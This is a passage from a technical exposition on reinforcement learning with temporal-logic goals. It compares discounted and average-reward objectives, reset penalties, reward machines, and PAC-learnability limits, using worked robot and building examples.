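The term h(s), called the bias, measures how much the agent gains or loses before its run settles into a long-run pattern. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so the average reward determines the ranking and the bias matters only when averages are equal. But how close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment, as it did for the ramp and the corridor. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1. In the two-place building with the sticking door, the best return at γ = 0.999 is 1,000 from the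 vault and 999.89 from the dock, so a learner has to detect a difference of 0.11.

The title of the 2019 paper is stronger than its argument supports. Expected discounted return from a fixed starting state does rank all policies, including those that a neural network can represent. Naik and colleagues object that this ranking gives too much weight to the early part of an endless task, which is a reason to choose a different objective. They also accept that discounting may be useful inside an algorithm that aims at average reward.

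Later experiments have often used discounting to approximate average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates agents by average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, on the grounds that these approximately solve the average-reward problem when γ is close to 1. It also tests reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward during learning and so removes most of the large value that all states share. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses a similar algorithm.

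### Frequency and satisfaction

Under the per-visit reward, a policy's average reward is the expected long-run share of steps that are accepting. *Optimal control in Markov decision processes via distributed optimization* (2015) uses this reward for tasks where frequency matters, such as visiting critical regions as often as possible. GF a does not require frequent visits. Like the robot whose waits double, a run whose accepting steps are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies GF a but has an average reward of 0.

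This low score does little harm by itself, because the agent can usually choose a policy that satisfies GF a and has a positive average. A problem arises when a policy with frequent accepting steps is also risky. Suppose a robot must choose once between two wings of a building. In the east wing, it has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a room where every step is accepting, and otherwise it falls into an inescapable pit. In the west wing, it follows a safe circuit on which every tenth step is accepting.

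| Choice | Probability of GF a | Average reward | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East wing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50 | 500 |
| West wing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 9.6 | 99.6 |

The east wing has both the higher average reward and the higher discounted return, although the west wing satisfies GF a with certainty. Raising γ towards 1 does not reverse this order. The ratio of the east wing's discounted return to the west wing's falls from 8.4 at γ = 0.9 towards 5, the ratio of their average rewards.

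The average reward is 0.6 for the ramp and 1 for the corridor, which equals the satisfaction probability in each case, whatever the corridor's length. Average reward therefore removes the bias against slow routes but keeps the bias towards frequent visits.

Now suppose the robot can climb out of the pit with probability 0.001 per attempt and can always walk back to the junction. It can try the east wing as often as necessary, so it is certain to reach the good room eventually. Its average reward is then 1, and it satisfies GF a with probability 1. The conflict disappears because the environment is now communicating, so the robot no longer has to risk permanent failure to make more frequent visits.

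### Absolute liveness, stability and fairness

A communicating environment is not enough if the specification itself makes mistakes permanent. Kazemi and colleagues therefore classify specifications by what happens when steps are added to or removed from the beginning of a run:

- Absolute liveness: at least one run satisfies the specification, and every satisfying run still satisfies it after any finite prefix is added. An LTL formula φ has this property if some run satisfies it and φ is equivalent to F φ.
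- Stability: every satisfying run still satisfies the specification after any finite prefix is removed.
- Fairness: the specification has both properties.

| Specification | Absolute liveness | Stable | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| G a | no | yes | no |
| F a | yes | no | no |
| a ∨ F b | no | no | no |
| G a ∨ GF b | no | yes | no |
| GF a | yes | yes | yes |
| FG a | yes | yes | yes |

The third row shows why ordinary liveness is too weak. Any finite history can be extended to satisfy a ∨ F b, since b can still occur later. But a run in which a holds only at the first step and b never holds satisfies the formula, and adding a step before it where neither a nor b holds makes the run violate the formula.

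Joining two absolute liveness specifications with "or" always gives another, and so does joining them with "and", unless no run satisfies both. The patrol GF east ∧ GF west is therefore an absolute liveness specification, but FG a ∧ FG ¬a is not, because no run satisfies it.

"Always safe" (G safe) is excluded because adding one unsafe step to the front of a safe run violates it. If a plant overheats, the specification stays violated even if the plant can cool down and restart. The best satisfaction probability can therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1 in a communicating environment. An agent learning in a single lifetime may also discover that an action is unsafe only by taking it, which already violates the specification.

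Kazemi and colleagues point out that F φ expresses the eventual satisfaction of any specification φ and has absolute liveness if φ is satisfiable. Applying F to G safe gives FG safe, which allows any finite number of accidents. A plant can overheat a thousand times before its controller learns to prevent it and still satisfy FG safe. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but it does not replace a real safety limit.

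In a communicating environment, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness specification is either 0 or 1, because repeated attempts can raise any positive chance of success to 1. Suppose some policy has a 1 per cent chance of reaching an accepting end component of the product from the starting state. If an attempt fails, the agent can return to the starting state of the environment and try again. The failed attempt becomes a finite prefix, which cannot invalidate a later success. The probability that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and the probability that every attempt fails tends to 0 as the number of attempts grows.

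### Why the product needs a reset action

To try again, the agent must return both the environment and the automaton to their starting states. For the same reason, average-reward learning algorithms need the product of the two to be communicating, but it may not be communicating even if the environment is.

Kazemi and colleagues give the example (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), which requires a run to settle permanently on either a or not a. Their automaton waits, then guesses which of the two will hold from then on, and can never change its guess. The robot can still move freely through the building, but no policy takes the product from one accepting part to the other, so an agent that guesses wrongly while exploring cannot correct the mistake.

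The solution is an extra action, *reset*, which returns the automaton to its starting state and leaves the environment unchanged. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every accepting step, a negative reward c at every reset, and 0 otherwise. Because the reset is internal to the agent, the agent can use it even when nobody can put a physical robot back where it started.

With this action, the product is communicating. From any product state, the agent can return to the environment's starting state, however the automaton's state changes on the way. Resetting the automaton then returns the whole product to its starting state, from which the agent can reach every other reachable product state.

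The learner can track the environment and the automaton separately, so it doesn't need to construct the product in advance. Kazemi and colleagues also use "hard resets" to speed up learning. If the automaton enters a state from which it can never take another accepting step, it automatically returns to its initial state and the agent receives the penalty c.

### How large the penalty must be

If the penalty for a reset is too small, the agent can earn a high average reward by failing repeatedly. The specification in the 2022 paper is F(G a ∨ GF b). If a means that a lamp is lit and b means that the robot is at the boiler, the robot must eventually either keep the lamp lit for good or visit the boiler infinitely often.

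Suppose the robot can keep the lamp lit only by staying beside it, and even then the lamp goes out with probability 0.1 at each step. The robot can stay and relight the lamp in one step whenever it goes out, or it can walk a circuit that passes the boiler every tenth step. If it stays, it violates the specification with probability 1, because the lamp keeps going out and the robot never visits the boiler. The circuit satisfies the specification and has an average reward of 0.1.

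While the agent stays by the lamp, it can guess that the lamp will remain lit, collect a reward at each step until the lamp goes out, and then reset. The average cycle lasts 12 steps: one to relight the lamp, ten until it goes out again, and one for the reset. Nine of these steps are accepting, so the average reward is (9 + c)/12. At c = −1, this is 0.67, so the agent prefers the lamp to the boiler. The boiler has the higher average only if c is below −7.8.

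Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always works. Their proof covers positional policies, which choose one fixed action in each product state. It has three steps:

1. A policy that resets only finitely often has an average reward of at least 0, because every reward except the reset penalty is non-negative. The best average is therefore at least 0.
2. Among the policies that keep resetting, let p_min be the lowest long-run frequency of resets. It is positive because a finite product has only finitely many positional policies. If a policy resets with frequency p, its average is at most p · c + (1 − p). When c is below −1/p_min, the first term is below −1, so the average is below −p and the policy cannot be optimal.
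3. An optimal policy therefore resets only finitely often. If its average is positive, every set of states in which its runs can settle must have the same average, since the product is communicating and the agent could otherwise move to a better set. Each of these sets therefore contains an accepting step. After its last reset, the run satisfies the specification with probability 1, and by absolute liveness, so does the whole run.

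The remaining case is an optimal average of 0. No policy can then satisfy the specification with positive probability, because such a policy could settle in an accepting component and earn a positive average. All policies are therefore equally good for the specification. (The published proof claims that no accepting step is reachable in this case. This is too strong, since the lamp alone would allow some accepting steps between resets, but the conclusion still holds.)

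The bound −1/p_min depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer does not know. In the lamp example, the cycle has one reset every 12 steps, so the bound requires c to be below −12, or lower if another policy resets less often. If the probability that the lamp goes out falls to 0.001, the average cycle lasts 1,002 steps, and c must be below about −899 for the boiler to have the higher average.

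With c fixed in advance, the method is therefore not an optimality-preserving translation, because no single penalty works for every choice of transition probabilities. At c = −150 and a failure probability of 0.001, staying by the lamp has an average reward of 0.85, although it violates the specification with certainty. If the failure probability is exactly 0, staying by the lamp satisfies the specification. The designer could choose an extremely large penalty, but each exploratory reset would then greatly change the agent's estimates, which can slow learning.

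### A policy with unbounded memory

The guarantee also does not cover every policy that maximises average reward. Kazemi and colleagues illustrate this with FG a in an environment where the agent can move freely between two states, only one of which is labelled a. Under one policy, the agent stays in the a state forever and the average reward is 1. Under another, it sees a for one step and resets, then for two steps and resets, then for three steps, and so on.

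A reset does not change the labels of the run, so the second policy violates FG a only if the agent also leaves the a state between these periods. Suppose it leaves for one step each time and the penalty is 100. Its average reward is about 0.80 after 1,000 periods and about 0.998 after 100,000. The average tends to the maximum of 1 because the resets and departures become increasingly rare, even though the agent violates the specification with certainty.

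No fixed penalty prevents this, because its contribution to the average tends to 0 if its frequency does. The second step of the proof excludes such policies by considering only positional ones, among which the reset frequency has a positive minimum. This restriction is mild in practice because Q-learning stores one value for each product state and action, so it returns a positional policy. However, a high measured average reward does not show that an arbitrary controller satisfies the specification.

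### Environments with passing states

The 2026 article extends the method to weakly communicating environments, such as the building with a loading bay that the robot soon leaves for good, but there the specification must be a fairness specification. Suppose the robot can pick up a badge only in the bay. F badge is an absolute liveness specification, but if the robot leaves the bay without the badge, it can never satisfy F badge. GF vault does not depend on what happened in the bay, so the robot can still satisfy it.

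Kazemi and colleagues describe weakly communicating environments as the most general class in which a known algorithm can guarantee the best average reward from a single stream of experience. In the building with the two wings and the inescapable pit, a learner that tries the east wing once may never get another chance to learn about the west wing.

### Differential Q-learning

The agent learns with Differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action of the product, and one further estimate, r̄, of the best average reward. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent calculates the error

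δ = r − r̄ + (the maximum over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)

and updates both estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

r̄ ← r̄ + η · α · δ

Here α is the step size and η is a positive constant. For example, if r = 1, r̄ = 0.4, the best value in the next state is 2.5 and Q(s, a) = 2, the error is 1.1. With α = η = 0.1, Q(s, a) rises to 2.11 and r̄ to 0.411.

Subtracting r̄ replaces discounting, because Q now measures only the agent's gain or loss relative to the average. In the building with the sticking door, the best average is 1, and the dock's value is lower than the vault's by 1/9, the expected number of failed attempts before the door opens. The learner can therefore estimate this difference of 0.11 directly, without the value of about 1,000 that the dock and vault share at γ = 0.999.

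The convergence result that Kazemi and colleagues cite requires a communicating environment, suitably decreasing step sizes, and endless updates of every state-action pair, with no pair updated infinitely more often than another. It also requires the equations for the optimal values to have a unique solution up to an added constant. This condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose there are two vaults, staying at either one earns 1 per step, and moving between them takes one step and earns nothing. The equations then hold whenever the values of the two vaults differ by at most 1.

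*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* tests its convergence theorem with Differential Q-learning in two environments, one communicating and one weakly communicating. Each environment has solutions that differ by more than a constant.

Research on the speed of convergence is more recent. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) studies a closely related algorithm, which uses a reference value instead of the separate estimate r̄. It also cites a method by Zurek and Chen that needs the fewest samples possible, up to logarithmic factors, in weakly communicating environments. That method requires a simulator that can sample any state and action, and it solves a discounted problem. So discounting can be an efficient way to compute a policy even when the objective is average reward.

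### Learning without resets

In 2022, Kazemi and colleagues tested their method on ten communicating environments with absolute liveness specifications. The smallest had 4 states and the largest had 2,592, with 15,426 states in its product. They compared the method with the goal-state scheme of Hahn and colleagues and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, both trained with Q-learning.

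In the first experiment, training ran without environment resets. For each method and environment, the researchers sampled 200 combinations of learning parameters and trained the agent for 10 million steps with each. The new method's penalty ranged from 1 to 200. For the older schemes, ζ and γ_B ranged from 0.5 to 0.995, and the ordinary discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.99999.

In many of the environments, the older schemes never produced a policy with a positive satisfaction probability. In every environment, the new method produced policies with satisfaction probability 1 under at least some parameter settings. This shows that learning in a single lifetime is possible, but not that most parameter settings work.

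The experiment also does not isolate the effect of average reward, because the new method differs from the older ones both in using average reward and in giving the agent a reset action for the automaton. The older schemes may have failed because the agent could not leave the wrong part of the product, which would be a problem under any criterion. A discounted scheme with the same reset action would have been a useful comparison.

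In the second experiment, the older schemes could reset the environment periodically, while the new method still could not. The researchers tuned all parameters by hand to minimise training time and confirmed with a model checker that the resulting policies were optimal. The times below are averages over five runs.

| Environment | States in the product | Average reward (seconds) | Hahn and colleagues (seconds) | Bozkurt and colleagues (seconds) |
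|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

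The average-reward method was the fastest in three environments and tied in one, while at least one discounted scheme was faster in the other six. The total times were similar, at 41.1, 45.5 and 42.9 seconds, which supports the claim that the average-reward method is competitive, especially since it had to recover from its own mistakes. But it was slower than both discounted schemes on the two largest products, taking about five times as long as the faster scheme on doublegrid and 2.6 times as long on busyRingMC4.

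The penalties in this experiment were mostly much smaller than the proof requires. The proof's bound, −1/p_min, is always below −1, but a penalty of −1 was enough in eight of the ten environments. The other two used −2 and −150, so the designer may need to tune the penalty for each environment.

The tests evaluated only the final policies, not how the agents behaved while learning. In the windy environment, the fastest setting had an exploration rate of 0.95, so the agent chose most of its actions at random during training. For a physical robot with only one lifetime, training is part of the task. Absolute liveness ensures that early failures don't violate the specification, but it doesn't limit how many occur or how much damage they do.

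The 2026 article repeats these training times and adds experiments with a second objective, but all its experiments still use tables of values. Kazemi and colleagues leave function approximation to future work, so their results do not test Naik and colleagues' argument that average reward is the better choice when a table is impossible.

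## Average reward from a reward machine with memory

The method of Kazemi and colleagues excludes "always safe", because a single violation is final. Average reward can still express this goal if a reward machine records whether a violation has happened. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le and colleagues extend this idea to every ω-regular specification in every finite environment. Their translation has no discount factor or penalty to tune. However, the machine can be very large, and one wrong action can end any further reward.

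### Two states for "always" and "eventually"

For G dock, a machine with two states is enough. In the state *intact* it pays 1 per step. The first step that ends outside the dock takes it to *broken*, and from that step on it pays 0. The expected reward at step t is therefore the probability that the robot has not left the dock by then. As t grows, this probability falls towards the probability that the robot never leaves, and the running mean of the rewards tends to the same limit. Hence

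Average reward = Pr[ the run satisfies G dock ]

This holds for every policy and all transition probabilities. In the chemical plant with the clogged cooling line, flushing has an average reward of 0.9 and waiting has 0, whether the plant overheats at step 100 or step 1 million.

For F vault, the machine gives a reward of 0 until the first visit to the vault and 1 from then on. The expected reward at step t is the probability of a visit by step t, which rises towards the probability of F vault. Alur and colleagues use machines of this kind to prove that "always" and "eventually" goals have optimality-preserving translations to average reward. The machines read only labels, so a designer can use them unchanged in any building with the same labels.

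### A car that must refuel once

For some goals, no reward function without memory works. In an example by Le and colleagues, a car at home can stay there or drive to a petrol station, and from the station it can only drive home. Every action always succeeds. The car must visit the station exactly once, which is specified as (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p marks arrival at the station.

Suppose that a reward function assigns a fixed number to each transition, and that all policies with the highest average reward satisfy the specification. This leads to a contradiction:

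1. A satisfying run stays at home for some number of steps, makes one round trip and then stays at home forever.
2. The round trip takes two steps, so it has no effect on the long-run average. The average reward is simply the reward for staying at home.
3. A car that never leaves home has the same average reward, so it is also optimal. But it violates the specification.

The proof does not depend on unknown probabilities, so even a designer who knows everything about this environment cannot find suitable rewards. A reward machine with three states can solve the problem by recording whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 for each step at home after exactly one visit. A car that never refuels receives no reward, and a second visit permanently stops the rewards.

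### One prescribed action in each state

Suppose first that the designer of a reward machine for an arbitrary specification knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The designer can still find the end components of the product. Satisfying runs settle in accepting end components, so the designer might give a reward of 1 for every step inside one.

Le and colleagues use a two-state example to show why this fails. In the first state the agent can stay or move to the second, and from the second it can only move back. Its goal is to visit the second state infinitely often. The two states together form an accepting end component, so the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step even if it never leaves the first state. Staying there forever gives the highest possible average reward but a satisfaction probability of 0. Rewarding only visits to the second state would bring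 back the bias towards frequent visits.

Their solution is to reward only one way of behaving inside the component. An accepting simple end component is an accepting end component with exactly one action in each state. An agent that always takes this action almost surely visits every state of the component infinitely often, so it satisfies the specification. In the two-state example, the only such component is the one in which the agent keeps moving between the two states.

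Every accepting end component contains a simple one. To find it, the designer picks a state with several actions and a path from it to an accepting state that does not return to the chosen state. The designer keeps the first action on this path, deletes another action available in the chosen state, and removes any states that the agent can no longer reach from there. The other remaining states keep all their actions, so the agent can still get from them to the chosen state. The result is a smaller accepting end component, and repeating the procedure leaves one action per state.

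Because simple components can overlap, the designer puts them in an ordered list that covers every state belonging to a simple component. The prescribed action in a covered state comes from the first component on the list that contains the state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step in covered states. If the agent takes an action other than the prescribed one in a covered state, the machine enters a sink state and never gives a reward again. An agent that follows the prescribed actions can move to a component earlier on the list but never to a later one, so it eventually stays in a single component.

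A deviation has to end the reward permanently. If it only stopped the reward for a few steps, a robot could violate FG dock with certainty and still have an average reward of 1 by visiting the vault less and less often, as with the reset penalty. With the sink state, the first visit reduces its average reward to 0.

In the building with the sticking door, GF vault has two accepting simple components: staying at the vault, and choosing *go* in both places. The order of the list determines which one the machine rewards at the vault.

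| Policy, starting at the dock | Probability of GF vault | Average reward if staying comes first | Average reward if *go* in both places comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the vault and stay there | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose *go* at every step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Visit after waits of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some satisfying policies earn nothing under either list, which an optimality-preserving translation allows.

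### A record of observed transitions

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine must find out during the run. Its state then has three parts: the state of the automaton, the set E of product transitions that have occurred so far, and a flag that is up or down. The flag starts up. At each step, the machine treats E as the complete graph of the product, finds the accepting simple end components of this graph and applies the following rules:

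- If the flag is up and the current state belongs to one of these components, pay 1. Otherwise pay 0.
- If the transition is new, add it to E and raise the flag.
- If the transition is not new and the agent has deviated from the prescribed action, lower the flag.

The flag replaces the sink state because a new transition can change the components and the prescribed actions. The product has finitely many transitions, so these changes can happen only finitely many times.

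The machine may reward the wrong behaviour at first. Suppose the robot shuttles across the icy ramp, where each crossing ends in the pit with probability 0.05. After a safe crossing in each direction, the observed transitions form an accepting simple component, and the machine starts to give rewards. The robot falls on its 20th crossing on average. The fall is a new transition that leads out of the supposed component, so the rewards stop and the average reward is 0. If the robot stays at the vault after its first safe crossing, the rewards never stop. This policy has an average reward of 0.95, which is also its satisfaction probability.

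The record E is useful even for GF goals, where the past does not affect whether a run can still satisfy the specification. Le and colleagues prove this with a second example, adapted here to the robot, which must visit either of two vaults infinitely often. It can take a slide. With probability p, the slide leads to the east vault, where the robot stays, and otherwise it leads into a pit. The robot can instead wait for a lift, which arrives with probability q at each step and takes it to the west vault and back.

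If p = 1 and q = 0, only the slide satisfies the specification, so a reward function without memory must give more reward for a step in the east vault than for a step of waiting. If p is instead slightly below 1 and q slightly above 0, the robot that waits still spends almost all its time waiting, so its average reward hardly changes. The slide therefore still has the higher average reward, even though only waiting now satisfies the specification with certainty.

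The machine with a record avoids this problem. Until the lift has come, it gives no reward for waiting, and soon after the first round trip it starts to give a reward of 1 per step. If the lift arrives on one step in a million, these rewards begin after about a million steps, but the average reward is still 1.

### Two inequalities that prove the translation

The translation theorem states that, for all transition probabilities, every policy with the highest average reward from this machine also has the highest satisfaction probability. It follows from two inequalities:

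1. The average reward of any policy is at most its satisfaction probability.
2. For any policy π, there is a policy π′ whose average reward is at least the satisfaction probability of π.

To prove the first inequality, consider a single run. After some point no new transitions occur, so E stops changing. From then on, the run either receives reward 1 at every step or eventually receives no more reward, so its long-run average is 1 or 0. If the average is 1, the agent stays in a component that is accepting and simple according to E, and always takes the prescribed actions. It repeats these actions infinitely often, so with probability 1 it has observed all their possible outcomes. The component is therefore a real end component of the product, and the run satisfies the specification. The policy's average reward is the probability of a run with average 1, which cannot exceed the satisfaction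 probability.

For the second inequality, let π′ follow π until the run first reaches a state in a real accepting simple end component, and then take that component's actions forever. A run of π that satisfies the specification almost surely reaches such a state, because it settles in an accepting end component and visits all of its states. Since π′ matches π until then, it reaches such a state with at least the satisfaction probability of π. It then takes only one action in each state of the component, and E contains no other actions for these states. Once the agent has observed all the outcomes, the machine prescribes exactly these actions and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The proof only requires that π′ exists, so nobody needs to know it in advance.

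Let v be the best achievable satisfaction probability. The second inequality implies that some policy has an average reward of at least v, and the first implies that no policy has more. A policy with an average reward of v must therefore have satisfaction probability v.

The same argument covers nearly optimal policies. If a policy's average reward is at least v − ε, so is its satisfaction probability. For example, if v is 0.95, a policy with an average reward of 0.94 satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.94. In the scheme that discounts only at accepting steps, however, a policy that was certain to fail could score 0.99. The inequalities also hold for policies with unbounded memory, which the guarantee of Kazemi and colleagues did not cover.

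### Why labels are not enough

Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only labels can express GF b in every environment. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each of the 100 steps after a visit to the vault. A patrol that returns every 1,000 steps has an average reward of 0.1. A risky route that reaches the vault and stays there with probability 0.9 has an expected average reward of 0.9, so the robot chooses it, although the patrol satisfies GF vault with certainty. A machine that rewards the 10,000 steps after each visit fails in the same way if the patrol takes long enough to return.

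The general proof uses the fact that the machine has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat a cycle if it keeps reading the same label. Any cycle in which b always holds must give more reward per step than any cycle in which b never holds. Otherwise, average reward would not correctly rank an environment that always produces b above one that never does. If b keeps occurring but only after very long gaps, the machine spends almost all its time in a cycle without b, so its average reward is close to the lower level. An alternative that leads to constant b with probability just below 1 then has a higher average reward, even though it is less likely to satisfy GF b.

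Le and colleagues avoid this problem by building the machine for a particular set of states and actions. Their machine reads the robot's location, so it can detect a patrol of 1,000 steps and reward all of it after the first full round. Alur and colleagues had explicitly left open whether a machine designed for a given environment could work. Le and colleagues prove that it can, but the designer must build a new machine for every building with different states or actions.

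### The size of the record

If the designer knows exactly which transitions are possible, the reward machine needs only one more state than the automaton. The general machine needs a separate state for every possible set E, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of conceivable transitions. For example, with 25 places, four actions and a two-state automaton, the machine for known transitions needs three states. The product has 50 states, and each action could lead to any of the 25 places, so there are 5,000 conceivable transitions and 2^5000 possible sets, a number with 1,506 digits.

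A computer can easily store one such set in 5,000 bits, but an algorithm that learns a separate value for each machine state would have far too many to learn. Even with partial knowledge that limits each action to at most five known places, there are still 2^1000 possible sets.

Le and colleagues say it is unclear whether a designer can find, in polynomial time, a simple component for every state that belongs to one. They propose finding the largest accepting end components with standard graph algorithms and choosing one simple component inside each, which takes polynomial time. The theorem still holds because an agent in the larger component can reach the chosen one.

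### Learning when payment can end for good

The combination of environment and machine is usually multichain, even when the environment is communicating. A car that has refuelled twice can never return to the state "one visit". In the building with the sticking door, a robot that has observed every transition and then deviates once never earns another reward, although it can still satisfy GF vault. An agent that explores during a single lifetime can therefore permanently lose the reward signal, so in practice it needs a simulator that can restart both the environment and the machine.

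The paper by Le and colleagues contains no experiments, and its learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. Yu and Heidt avoid discounted problems in their basic algorithm for multichain environments, which needs to know only which transitions are possible. It works in three stages:

1. Use the graph of possible transitions to divide the states into communicating groups and states that the agent must eventually leave for good.
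2. Learn the best average reward that the agent can get by staying in each group.
3. Learn whether to stay in each group and collect its average reward or to leave through one of its exits.

In the building with the icy ramp, the dock, the vault and the pit are separate groups, with averages of 0, 1 and 0. Crossing from the dock gives an expected average of 0.95, so the algorithm selects a policy that crosses once and stays. Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite time, but the theorem gives no way to tell when that time has come. The learner may also need data from several runs, because one run may never visit all the relevant groups.

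Their algorithm and the small machine of Le and colleagues both require knowing which transitions are possible. A designer who knows this could therefore use the two together and avoid the exponential record.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* instead uses a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The method guarantees a nearly optimal result only in comparison with policies that give every action a positive probability. This is a serious limitation when choices are irreversible. At the vault beside the icy ramp, every such policy eventually chooses *go* again and keeps crossing until the robot falls into the pit. The best average reward among these policies is therefore 0, although 0.95 is achievable. The same problem arises in the machine of Le and colleagues wherever the agent has a choice, because a policy that tries every action eventually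 deviates.

### Optimal policies that dawdle

Average reward ignores any finite delay. Under the machine for F vault, a robot that waits at the dock for a million steps before visiting the vault gets an average reward of 1, and so does a robot that leaves at once. Both policies satisfy F vault, so the translation is correct, but most designers would prefer the faster policy.

For "always" goals, the indifference can matter more. Suppose a plant is certain to overheat eventually, whatever its controller does. Every policy then has an average reward of 0, so the criterion ranks a policy that delays the failure until step 1 million no higher than one that fails at step 1.

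Bias optimality, a finer criterion, can break such ties. Among the policies with the highest average reward, it selects those with the highest bias, which is what a policy gains or loses before the run settles. Under the machine for F vault, if a policy is certain to reach the vault, each step of delay lowers its bias by 1. A bias-optimal robot therefore prefers a corridor of 11 steps to one of 101, but it still rejects a ramp that succeeds with probability 0.6. In the doomed plant, a bias-optimal policy postpones the failure for as long as possible. A Blackwell optimal policy breaks these ties in the same way.

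Yu and Heidt show how much reward an average-optimal policy can lose early on. In their example, an agent is about to leave a group of states for a place where it will receive a reward of 1 per step forever. It can go straight to the exit and receive a reward of −K, or take one extra step and collect a total of 2. Both routes have an average reward of 1, but the rewards collected before the exit differ by K + 2, and K can be arbitrarily large. The basic algorithm may choose either route, so Yu and Heidt add two more algorithms, one of which aims for nearly bias-optimal policies. They report that both consistently improved early rewards in preliminary experiments.

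Breaking ties by bias does not make the robot visit the vault more often. Once the robot has settled in a simple component, the reward machine of Le and colleagues gives a reward of 1 per step, however rarely the robot reaches the vault. A circuit that passes the vault every 10 steps can therefore have the same long-run average reward as one that passes it every 1,000 steps.

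## Two environments that finite experience cannot tell apart

Even with a correct translation, the agent must still find an optimal policy from experience. For goals such as F vault, G dock and GF vault, no fixed amount of experience is enough in every environment, whatever rewards the agent uses. Yang and colleagues prove this with two small environments that differ only in which action leads to the goal.

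### Two buttons and a hatch

Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with a red button and a green button. In the first building, each press of the red button opens a hatch to the vault with probability p, and each press of the green button opens a hatch to a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second building, the buttons' effects are swapped. The robot drops through any hatch that opens and cannot leave the vault or the pit. Its goal is F vault.

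A robot that always presses the right button reaches the vault with probability 1, however small p is, while one that always presses the wrong button reaches it with probability 0. Until a hatch opens, the robot's experience is the same in both buildings.

The probability that N presses open no hatch is (1 − p)^N, so

Probability of at least one informative press = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.00001 and N = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases the robot can only guess. It needs about 69,000 presses for an even chance of seeing a hatch open, but for any fixed number of presses, a small enough p makes this chance negligible.

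### Probably approximately correct

The usual standard for learning from finite experience is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. N may depend on ε, δ, the objective, and the numbers of states and actions, but the same N must work for all transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues also require N to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

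The two buildings rule out such an N in three steps:

1. A hatch opens with probability p whichever button the robot presses. The robot reaches the vault if its last press was red in the first building, or green in the second. A policy's probabilities of success in the two buildings therefore add up to 1, and no policy can be within ε of the best in both if ε is below 0.5.
2. If no hatch has opened, the data do not depend on the building. In at least one building, the learner then returns a nearly optimal policy with probability at most 0.5.
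3. In that building, the learner fails with probability at least 0.5 · (1 − p)^N. For this to be at most δ, N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

At δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 161,000 if p is 0.00001. The bound grows without limit as p falls, so no N works for every p. The bound still applies even if the learner can put the robot in any state and sample any action there.

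The full theorem covers all of LTL. A specification is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Visit the vault within the first three steps" is therefore PAC-learnable, but F vault, G dock and GF vault are not.

For the negative half, Yang and colleagues relabel the two buildings. Every specification that fails the test has a pattern of labels that gives one verdict if repeated forever, but different labels could still reverse that verdict after any finite number of repetitions. The lobby produces this pattern. For G safe, the lobby and the vault are safe and the pit is not. For GF a, a holds only in the vault. In both cases the run satisfies the specification, with probability 1, exactly when the robot reaches the vault, so the same lower bound applies. Some specifications need chains of states instead of single rooms,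 but the argument is the same.

For the positive half, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the run satisfies the specification within a fixed horizon of H steps. An existing algorithm for fixed-length tasks then gives the guarantee. The two terms of its sample bound grow with H³/ε² and H⁴/ε, so making the horizon ten times longer raises the bound by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

### Fifteen algorithms and a shrinking probability

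Yang and colleagues also measured how existing methods behave as p falls. They combined five reward schemes, including the per-visit reward, the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues and three schemes by Hahn and colleagues, with Q-learning and two related standard algorithms. They tested these 15 methods on the environment with the two actions, using five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training until their estimate of the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best had a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

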